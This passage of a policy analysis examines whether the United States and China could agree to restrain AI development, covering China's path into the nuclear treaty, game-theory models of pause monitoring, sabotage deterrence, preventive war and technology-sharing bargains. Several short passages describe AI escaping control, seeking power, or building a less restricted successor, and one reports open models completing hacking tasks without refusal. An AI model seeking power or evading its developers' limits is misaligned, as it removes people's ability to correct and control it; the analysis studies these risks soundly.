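Several of its interests then changed. As China opened its economy it wanted foreign reactors, and the sellers wanted assurances, so in 1984 it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. It also gained from the abstention of its neighbours, above all Japan. In 1988 American pressure ended a secret weapons programme in Taiwan, which served Beijing better than anything it could have done itself. After the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, China was isolated and needed ways to look responsible. France announced in June 1991 that it would join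 the treaty, which would leave China as the only recognised nuclear power outside. China announced its own decision two months later and joined in March 1992. (Its conduct took longer to change. In the mid-1990s a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium.)

China came to support nuclear non-proliferation only after it had nuclear weapons and other countries had accepted that it would keep them. But it did not wait for parity. When it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it had a few hundred warheads, while the United States and Russia each had more than 10,000. China could accept having far fewer warheads because the treaty put no limit on its arsenal and a small arsenal was enough to deter an attack.

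An AI treaty could meet the first of these conditions by counting China among the established powers and not restricting its AI development. The second is much less certain, because nobody knows whether the second-best AI would protect a country the way a small nuclear arsenal does. *Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap* (Su and Jia, 2025) warns that comparisons with nuclear weapons overlook how differently the two technologies work, and that treating AI as another Cold War leaves out everyone except the two leading powers. China's decision to join the NPT supports the second warning, since Japan, Taiwan and France all influenced it.

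### Whether Beijing means it

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks Chinese statements about AI safety are "performative" and meant to make the Americans look bad. There is some evidence for this. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, and the agencies that deal with AI played a supporting role. According to Geopolitechs, this suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations. The documents published with DeepSeek's V4 model omitted safeguards common in American laboratories. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua, concedes that Beijing has yet to set out a clear public agenda for the new dialogue. Xi followed his call for human control with a complaint about countries that put their own security above that of others, a reference to chip controls.

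Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers a less dismissive version of this reading in DigiChina. Lu argues that Beijing paid little attention to the safety of frontier models while Chinese models lagged, and became more interested as they approached the frontier. In Lu's view, talking about safety now helps China win customers and influence abroad, though Lu leaves open whether action will follow.

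What Beijing tells its officials and requires of its companies is better evidence of its views than what it tells foreigners. In September 2024, two years before Amodei's call for a slowdown, the cyberspace regulator's safety framework warned that future AI might seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a warning about a sudden leap in intelligence. The 2026 version warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

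Binding rules have followed. In May 2026 the regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents. Officials are drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, and in November the planning agency promised faster legislation on AI. Such rules can slow companies down. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the regulator finished writing its requirements.

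The *Qiushi* essay is part of this evidence because party officials are among the journal's main readers. But jacquesthibs points out that it does not call for slowing down, and that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The proposed remedies are also modest. A follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website calls for safety "red lines" but rejects any single regulatory template. It proposes building trust by starting international cooperation on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

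Both readings are probably partly right. A government can fear losing control of AI and also use that fear to argue against chip controls. Beijing has made real sacrifices to keep AI under control at home, which are hard to explain as an attempt to impress foreigners. But it has not yet done as much to keep dangerous models from spreading abroad, and in November Moonshot was still free to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. An order to withhold the next such model would be the best evidence so far that Beijing wants non-proliferation enough to give something up for it.

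## When mutual restraint pays better than racing

The United States and China might both be safer if they slowed down together, but each fears that the other would use the pause to pull ahead. Game theory can show when that fear should rule out an agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) applies it to a 36-month pause by a leading country and a follower six months behind. Public estimates put China about that far behind the United States.

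### Four outcomes and their payoffs

During the pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Each can comply or secretly resume development, which gives four possible outcomes. To calculate a country's payoff in each outcome, Gan multiplies what the country would have if it avoided catastrophe by the chance of avoiding one, then subtracts the costs.

Survival is worth 1 point. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split evenly if both pause or both race. If one races and the other never responds, the first gets all 4 points. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 points from a country's score, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

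| Outcome for one country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if it does | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival never responds | 0.8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

For a mutual pause the sum is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and the other rows work the same way.

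Without monitoring, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, the country gets 3.2 points by breaking out and 2.5 by pausing too. If the rival races, it gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing. So both race and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Of the 1.5 points each country loses, 0.9 come from the higher risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the cost of development.

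All these payoffs are assumptions. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and calls the other national values illustrative. The example shows how the parts of the problem depend on each other, but it can't predict how long a real treaty would last.

### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Monitoring changes the choice because a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme. Both countries then race, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable with these numbers because the other country gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

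A state that cheats undetected gains 0.7 points over complying (3.2 minus 2.5). Getting caught lowers its score by 2.2 points, from 3.2 to 1.0. Cheating therefore has no expected benefit once the chance of discovery reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.

The discovery has to come within the response window, the time a country has to detect a breakout and act before it loses its position. Gan puts this at 12 months at the start of the pause. If inspectors have the same chance of finding a continuing breakout each month, a monthly chance of about 3% gives them a 32% chance of finding it within the year. They would take 31 months on average to find it, but even that is enough to deter a country with so much to lose.

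The second condition for an agreement to hold is that the monitoring needed to deter a breakout takes no more points from either country than it gains by cooperating. Gan measures monitoring by the number of findings it would produce per month if a breakout were under way, and subtracts 27 points from each country's payoff for each monthly finding. Deterrence at the start takes 0.032 findings a month, which lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 points to 1.64, still more than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Before that deduction, cooperating gains each country 1.5 points over racing, so neither will accept monitoring that produces more than 0.056 findings a month.

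A defence ministry may find a 32% chance of detection hard to accept, because a rival that tried to break out would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. The lower rate of findings is enough only for a government that trusts its rival to calculate the same way.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

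The response window shrinks even if both countries comply, because both keep adding chips during the pause. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. That is twice its six-month lag, because it gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year as a result, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. If it started 12 months into the pause, it would catch up in 8.6 months, and if it started after 24 months, in 5.7, although the visible gap between the two countries would not have changed.

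As the window for finding a breakout shrinks, inspectors have to look harder to keep the same 32% chance of finding it. At month 18.9, the window is down to 6.9 months, and the burden of monitoring exactly cancels out what each country gains from cooperating. By month 24, deterrence would use up 1.8 of the 2.5 points, and both countries would rather race.

If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can afford it for a window as short as 3.4 months, and the agreement holds until month 31.8. After that, the pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so the calculation no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, they would need a window of 13.8 months but have only 12, so the agreement never starts.

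| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Restarting takes two months after a finding | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Both do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
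| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |
| Full-speed development to superhuman AI takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

When Gan varies the technical and cost inputs one at a time, the price of monitoring and the growth of compute move the date most, while the speed of AI progress hardly moves it. Because compute growth shrinks the window, a pause that also stopped both countries from adding chips would keep it open, though Gan does not model such a pause. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would run past every date in the table.

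According to Nuti, rough parity made cooperation on the nuclear treaty easier, but it makes cooperation on AI harder, because a follower with the leader's compute would catch up in 4.4 months. Chip controls that slow China down would therefore make a pause easier to keep, yet relief from them is one of the things Beijing most wants from a deal.

Even when both conditions hold, racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that if a country expects its rival to race, it does best by racing too. Monitoring makes cooperation possible, but each government still has to believe that the other will choose it.

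Gan also leaves out false alarms and the secrets that inspectors might learn, which would make an agreement harder, and repeated renewals, which could make one easier. The most important assumption may be that a follower wins something decisive just by passing a paused leader. In the simulation, a leader that waits out the whole pause still reaches superhuman AI first, at month 39.6. If only reaching superhuman AI first counts, the follower's breakout would not be decisive and the danger is smaller than the payoffs suggest.

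### If a government doubts the danger or prizes victory

The risks in the payoff table represent what governments believe, but some governments hold different beliefs. If a government thinks catastrophe is impossible, all three risks are zero, and Gan's formulas give 2.8 for a mutual pause, 4.2 for an unanswered breakout and 2.2 for a race. The gain from cooperating falls to 0.6 points, all from saved development costs, and deterring a breakout requires a 70% chance of detecting it. Monitoring would have to cost less than a quarter of the original price for the agreement to start. Both governments have to find monitoring worth paying for, so one that thinks catastrophe is impossible is enough to prevent the agreement.

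Valuing victory more weakens the agreement less than one might expect. If control is worth 8 points instead of 4, the necessary chance of detection rises from 32% to 50%, and the agreement ends at about month 11. At much higher values it lasts longer again, because a race endangers a prize that the two states would otherwise share, so each has more reason to avoid one. An agreement is hopeless with a government that both prizes victory and dismisses the danger, since deterring it would take an 85% chance of detection. Trump came close to that combination in September 2026, when he said that whoever wins AI wins and that the warnings were a hoax.

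Governments must fear a race enough to pay for monitoring, but extreme fear can also prevent an agreement. The scenario from which Gan builds the model puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 80%, twice the figure in the payoff table. A government that believed this would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so its rival could cheat safely. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, so cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation lasts until month 0.1.

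RAND, an American research organisation, also models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most mental tasks) in terms of what states perceive. In the model, each state weighs the benefit it expects from moving first against the risks it sees.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of losing control of superintelligence, and compares the harm of that loss with the value of winning safely. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both will race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Above about 8.9 times, each will pause even if the other races. Between those thresholds, each will pause only if it expects the other to pause, so a treaty could make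 the difference. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8.

Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control of AI is rising. They cite researchers' open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments began setting up in 2023. That evidence is out of date for Washington, where Trump has since refused to slow down, but the warning in *Qiushi* suggests they may be right about Beijing.

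### The Manhattan Trap

Some researchers deny that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for an American crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters of such a programme assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions but argue that they make racing a mistake.

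An AI able to defeat any army could also defeat the state that built it, if it escaped control. It could give a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to keep up, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. An American victory might then end the democracy that the programme's supporters want to protect.

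Katzke and Futerman argue that, for these reasons, each state would rather that both held back than win alone. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They call this a trust dilemma, because the only reason to race is the fear that the other will. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

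Their numbers, like Gan's, are invented. The disagreement is over whether winning alone is better than mutual restraint. In Gan's example it is, by 3.2 to 2.5, partly because a lone breakout carries only a 20% risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 34% or more, breaking out is no better than pausing, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. Nobody can estimate the risk well enough to tell 20% from 34%, so governments could sincerely disagree about which game they are playing.

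The argument works only on people who accept its assumptions. A president who expects AI to bring steady economic and military gains, rather than a sudden leap to superintelligence, can compete without falling into the trap. Katzke and Futerman also concede that racing can be rational for a state that does not trust its rival. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, so it builds one despite the danger to everybody.

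### Deterrence by sabotage

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, think that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), they predict that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that a threatened power would warn that it would wreck the rival's project first. They call this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the attacks could range from hacking data centres to striking them, or their power supply, with conventional weapons.

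*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, replies that the threat isn't credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's soil without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is also unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, particularly when there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

Better security could make the stand-off more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if laboratories could resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left. A government would then have to choose between accepting its rival's superintelligence and bombing a nuclear power.

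Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that states would be tempted to sabotage such projects whether or not anybody proposed it as a policy, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this temptation into deterrence. The first claim is plausible, since governments already hack each other constantly. But a government can't sabotage a project it hasn't found, so MAIM requires much the same information as a treaty, and governments have to get it without the other side's consent.

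The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has studied what would make such threats work. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky for a treaty whose members would be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. The proposal depends on governments being able to recognise a dangerous level of progress and stop it before anyone goes further. MAIM depends on this too, but without a treaty the two sides would have no agreed definition of that level.

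RAND's Philip Root is less hopeful that sabotage would keep the peace. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a one-off game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does best individually by sabotaging the other, so both do. Adding the prospect of new "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. In this game, rivals sabotage each other when cooperation fails, and the sabotage doesn't stop them from competing.

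### Preventive war

Neither racing nor waiting looks safe to a country that expects to lose. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing might attack American data centres and chip factories before the system was finished, hoping that a limited strike would not lead to nuclear war. As evidence, they cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly ended up fighting. A war game is good evidence that players will think of an attack, but weaker evidence that a real government would order one. Spying could remove the motive to attack, because a rival that can steal the model can keep up, but it would also remove the lead that the United States was racing for.

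RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) rate the danger much lower in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

The estimates differ partly because a state would have to hold several beliefs at once to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) observes that an adversary might doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The adversary might also doubt that the United States was about to gain such a lead, or that Washington would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. Each doubt makes war less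 attractive, and an American promise of restraint could strengthen the last if Beijing believed it.

The newsletter Import AI (2025) concludes from RAND's work that telling leaders how much powerful AI could change the world may make them more likely to consider an attack, although few people would want to keep them uninformed. Advocates of a treaty face the same problem, because a government frightened enough to accept inspectors may also consider striking first.

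War could also start by miscalculation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that states can count missiles but cannot reliably measure AI power, so both sides may expect to win. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Some analysts fear that AI could find the submarines that nuclear deterrence depends on. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could keep the submarines hidden even from a superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues reply that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make states quick to attack.

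Gan's payoffs leave out war, which probably makes racing look better than it is. If the chance of war adds 10 percentage points to the danger of a race, the payoff from racing falls from 1.0 to 0.7 and cooperation can last until about month 28. But once the total danger passes about 53%, a country that discovers a breakout does better to keep waiting than to join the race. Its threat to restart is then no longer credible, which makes restraint hard to enforce.

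Governments can also prepare for a bad outcome without agreeing on anything. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than race or restrict the pace of AI. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack, and less to fear from cheating by others if it signs a treaty.

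### Restricting third parties instead

If Washington and Beijing promised only to keep dangerous models from everyone else, most of the temptation to cheat in Gan's example would disappear. A country that secretly supplied a friendly government would gain a customer or a grateful ally, but no control over its main rival.

The same rule for deterrence applies. The chance of detection must be at least the extra gain from cheating divided by what the cheater would lose if discovered. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that keeping dangerous models from others is worth 0.5 points to each country, and that secretly supplying a friend would add 0.1. If discovery ends the agreement, the cheater loses 0.6, so a one-in-six chance of detection is enough. Each country gains only a third as much from this agreement as from a pause, so it would be willing to spend only a third as much on monitoring,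 though it could notice openly published weights without any.

Late discovery also matters less, because the other country has not fallen behind its rival in the meantime. But punishment is harder. In Gan's game, the other country can win back its position by restarting development. Here, publishing its own model in reply would only arm more criminals, so the country would need another penalty, such as cutting off chips or access to its market.

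Root also finds that there can be more room to cooperate on non-proliferation when the model includes risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and proliferation itself. But both countries would still face the 40% risk that Gan assigns to racing, minus any part that came from third parties.

A long pause would also need to restrict third parties. Gan's game has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would make a moratorium harder to sustain. Scher and colleagues estimate that a third country could catch up in a couple of years, so it could do so before the end of a 36-month pause that restricted only the United States and China.

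## What the leading state can offer, and whether it would be believed

The leader could persuade the follower to stop by offering it technology, rather than by pausing alongside it. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the follower promises not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. (The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power as well as inspecting them.) No outside authority enforces the deal. Each side keeps its word because the other would otherwise go back to racing.

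### Why shared technology can work better than money

If the leader paid the follower in full in advance, the follower could take the money and carry on with its research. If the leader paid in instalments instead, it would move further ahead while the follower held back, and eventually it would have so little to fear from a race that it could stop paying. A follower that expects this will want to resume racing before it falls too far behind. The leader can foresee that too, so the two may never agree.

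Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the gap between leader and follower constant. Each time the leader makes an advance, it passes on an older one. Because the follower never falls further behind, it could still resume the race, so the leader's reason to share does not weaken over time.

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of winning are high, avoiding a race also requires a gap that is neither too large nor too small. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 10 points more than losing it, and that sharing technology lowers the leader's payoff by 3 points and raises the follower's by 3. Without a deal, the follower would gain 1 point from its own research along the way, and its racing would lower the leader's payoff by 2 points through accidents and lost business.

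If the follower has a 30% chance of winning, racing is worth 4 points to it (0.3 × 10 + 1), so it turns down an offer worth 3. If its chance is only 5%, it would accept. But the leader would then lose 2.5 points in a race (0.05 × 10 + 2), less than the 3 it would give up by sharing, so it prefers to keep its technology. Both want the deal only when the follower's chance is between 10% and 20%. Fear of accidents widens that range. If the follower's racing did 3 points of damage instead of 2, the leader would share no matter how far behind the follower was.

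Stafford and Trager also find that neither side has to monitor the other perfectly. A follower that cheats has to pay for research even though the leader is already sharing discoveries with it, and an accident in a secret laboratory could expose the cheating. The leader can hide a discovery, but it can't gain much from it without using it. If the two agree on fixed delivery dates, the follower doesn't need to know when the leader made each discovery. Cheating becomes more tempting when the decisive breakthrough looks close, because a short burst of secret research might then win the race. That is a problem for AI, since Amodei thinks models could reach critical levels of capability soon.

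### Whether the gap suits a deal

The model gives no figure in months, so we can't use it to tell whether China's present lag is in the right range, and estimates differ on whether that lag is shrinking. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones in general capability since January 2026. On cyber tasks, Britain's AISI put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. But in the spring, the American testers at CAISI thought the gap was widening. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, they found that DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the top American models in mathematics but was much further behind in abstract reasoning and software development.

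The two governments' beliefs about the American lead matter more than its true size. Trump says the United States is at least a year ahead, and a leader that confident has little reason to make concessions. Many Chinese commentators think their country's laboratories have almost caught up, and they have some evidence. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, on its release, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Governments that each overrate their own side could reject a deal they would both accept if they agreed on the gap. Outside testing could help the two sides agree. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the joint American and British assessment put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. However, Beijing is unlikely to trust a test run by Washington and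 London.

A short gap also limits what the United States can offer. A country four months behind gains little from a six-month-old model, so Washington would have to hand over technology that was only weeks or a few months old and that China could not copy on its own. In Gan's example, most of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader without any deal. If that is even roughly right, much of what the United States might offer would reach China anyway.

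It is also hard to say which line of research China would give up. The obvious candidate is AI that can do AI research by itself, but it needs largely the same skills as a good programming assistant, which China would want to keep. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear precedent for major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

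### What Washington could trade

The best-known plan for trading AI benefits for restraint is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to common safety standards, sharing its benefits with members that would otherwise miss out, and jointly keeping high-risk systems away from non-members. The benefits could include subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power to run them, training for local experts, and cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of chips and software.

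O'Keefe intended these benefits mainly for poorer countries, with the United States and its democratic allies at the core of the agreement. The proposal leaves open whether China could join, but O'Keefe warns that the scheme would be seriously weakened if China stayed out and built its own chip industry. O'Keefe also warns that a state might take its share of chips or model weights and then leave, so each benefit has to be generous enough to attract members but of limited use to a state that defects. Few of the things China might want meet both conditions.

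More advanced chips would probably be worth more to China than anything else on offer, but they would also do the most to help it build dangerous AI. The chips that train a medical model can also train a hacking model. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model transfers of dual-use technology between countries that can also spend money on arms. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) uses the same kind of model and finds that a leader might refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology at all. One reason is that a country that grows richer from the technology can afford more weapons.

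Washington could attach conditions to chip sales. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025) proposes that states should be able to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. This would require less of Beijing than a halt to research, and Beijing might accept an international certificate more easily than an American licence. But a buyer that later lost its certificate would still have the chips. O'Keefe mentions built-in mechanisms that could stop a chip from being used for risky purposes, though nobody yet knows how well they would resist a determined government. Beijing already suspects tampering with the H200s it can buy, so it would be unlikely to welcome chips with these mechanisms.

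Renting out computing power is safer for the United States because the owner can end the service. The November rule on remote access restricts such rentals, so Washington would have to relax it.

**Access to models.** Chinese hospitals and companies could use the best American models through an interface, without getting the weights. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager see a case for providing all advanced AI this way. The supplier can watch for misuse and cut off customers who break the rules. Access still helps a rival's laboratories a little, because they can distil the model by training their own on its outputs.

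The United States could also give Chinese banks and power companies early help finding flaws in their software, as Anthropic did for selected defenders with Mythos. But even defensive information can help attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

Chinese developers seem to have something to learn about safety methods. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks in one evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, although this may reflect its developer's priorities more than a lack of knowledge. Yoshua Bengio, Robert Trager and many colleagues argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that some safety methods are riskier to share than others.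 A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more effective as a weapon, while a technique for confirming a chip's location does little to improve anyone's AI.

Nuclear history suggests that the most useful safety methods would be the hardest to share. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with Moscow and Beijing, which found that sharing complex safety technologies requires close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risks revealing sensitive information. Hatz also cites a model in which investing in safety can increase danger by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner.

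Safety methods are also a weak thing to trade for concessions, because the United States would be safer if Chinese laboratories used them. Beijing can therefore reasonably expect to get them without giving anything up.

**Medical and economic benefits.** A guaranteed supply of new medicines would help Chinese patients and teach Chinese laboratories very little about building AI. Sharing the software that designs the medicines would be riskier, because it could also help design chemical weapons. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager recount how researchers at a small American drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within a few hours, including the nerve agent VX. Washington should therefore offer the drugs and keep the design tools. It could also promise cheap AI services or a share of the profits from AI, but these would probably tempt China less than they would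 a poor country, because China has a large economy and its own AI companies.

Stafford and Trager's argument depends on the follower staying able to race. Medicines, profits and rented computing power don't preserve that ability, so they have the same weakness as cash. Chips, model weights and research methods do, but a country also needs them to build dangerous AI. An offer good enough to hold China to a deal would probably have to include some of them, and many in Congress would see that as arming a rival.

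### Whether civilian nuclear aid spread the bomb

The nuclear treaty had the same problem. It promised civilian technology to countries that gave up the bomb, but much of what a country learns from running a reactor is also useful for making weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that scholars still argue over whether the regime built around the International Atomic Energy Agency has done more harm than good, and that critics blame the offer of civilian technology in return for giving up the bomb.

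Research supports both sides. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme, but that countries in the NPT were less likely to. The help may not have been the cause, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor. Rebecca Gibbons found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some countries to join non-proliferation agreements, because most large suppliers began to require membership after India's 1974 nuclear explosion.

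Nuclear aid probably did give some countries skills useful for building weapons, but it also gave them something to lose. It worked better as an inducement once suppliers required countries to promise not to build weapons before receiving it. An AI treaty could also require the promise first, but there would be less time to correct a mistake, because a country that received the weights of a strong model could start misusing the model the same day.

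### A promise for after the breakthrough

China would also want a promise that the United States won't use superior AI to dominate it. Such a promise is easy to make and helps nobody build a model, but its value depends on how much Beijing believes it. Sharing technology doesn't solve this problem. The threat of a renewed race gives the leader a reason to keep its promise until it makes the decisive breakthrough, but after that it may have nothing more to fear. A leader can therefore sincerely promise restraint today and still have every reason to break the promise later, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

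Patell and Guest ask whether and how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Their paper mainly aims to prevent rivals from attacking out of fear, but a rival deciding whether to sign a treaty would need the same assurance.

Beijing may doubt an American promise of restraint for two reasons. The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may not restrain it after AI has made it far stronger. Forfeiting a trillion dollars would be an enormous loss now, but it might be a minor one in an economy that AI had made many times larger. The type-shift problem is that the government's intentions may change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same officials may grow more ambitious once dominance is within reach. Even if Beijing knew exactly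 what American leaders want in 2026, it would not know what they will want later.

### Costly signals

Anyone can make a promise, so governments try to make theirs believable with costly signals. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds.

| Signal | When the United States pays | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty |
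| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI respect that pledge |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing that work year after year |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | Valuable assets held by a third party |

Sunk and instalment costs work badly as signals here. A US government that secretly planned to dominate China would be even more eager than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked before its AI was ready, so it would pay them too. Beijing would learn nothing from the payment, and the money would be gone whether or not Washington kept its word.

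Tying hands can work in principle because it attaches a penalty to breaking the promise. In Patell and Guest's basic game, an aggressive government always does best by making the same pledge as a restrained one, so the pledge does not reveal which kind of government made it. The pledge holds only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominance. If dominance is worth 100 points and the damage to reputation is only 5, the pledge fails. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and a country with overwhelming power might not need anyone else's good opinion.

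A refundable deposit looks more promising because it puts something concrete at risk. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike cash in an account, the deposit would never have to be returned, so Washington could not wait for a repayment date and then attack. A dominant United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

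A deposit small enough for Congress to accept might be too small to deter a president who expected to dominate the world. The two countries would also have to find a host that both trusted, and Washington has spent years trying to keep advanced chips abroad from reaching unauthorized users.

### Removing the option of attack

The United States could go further and make an attack impossible, or nearly so. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. The simplest version is to build AI systems that lack the abilities an attack would require, or that refuse to help with one whoever gives the order. Developers can't yet make refusals reliable. Beijing would have to check the systems it knew about and be confident there were no secret ones. An AI that refused to plan an attack might still do research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Making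 the limits permanent could prevent developers from correcting a system that turned out to have bad goals.

Another idea is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Such weapons would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, or the United States could attack with the rest, and their sensors would have to be impossible for either side to fool. Limiting where a weapon works is simpler. A missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, but it would then be useless for retaliation too. Patell and Guest also consider a switch that would cut power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The Iran nuclear deal had a similar mechanism, which restored UN sanctions automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. However, a false alarm could trip the switch and disable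 American defences in the middle of a crisis.

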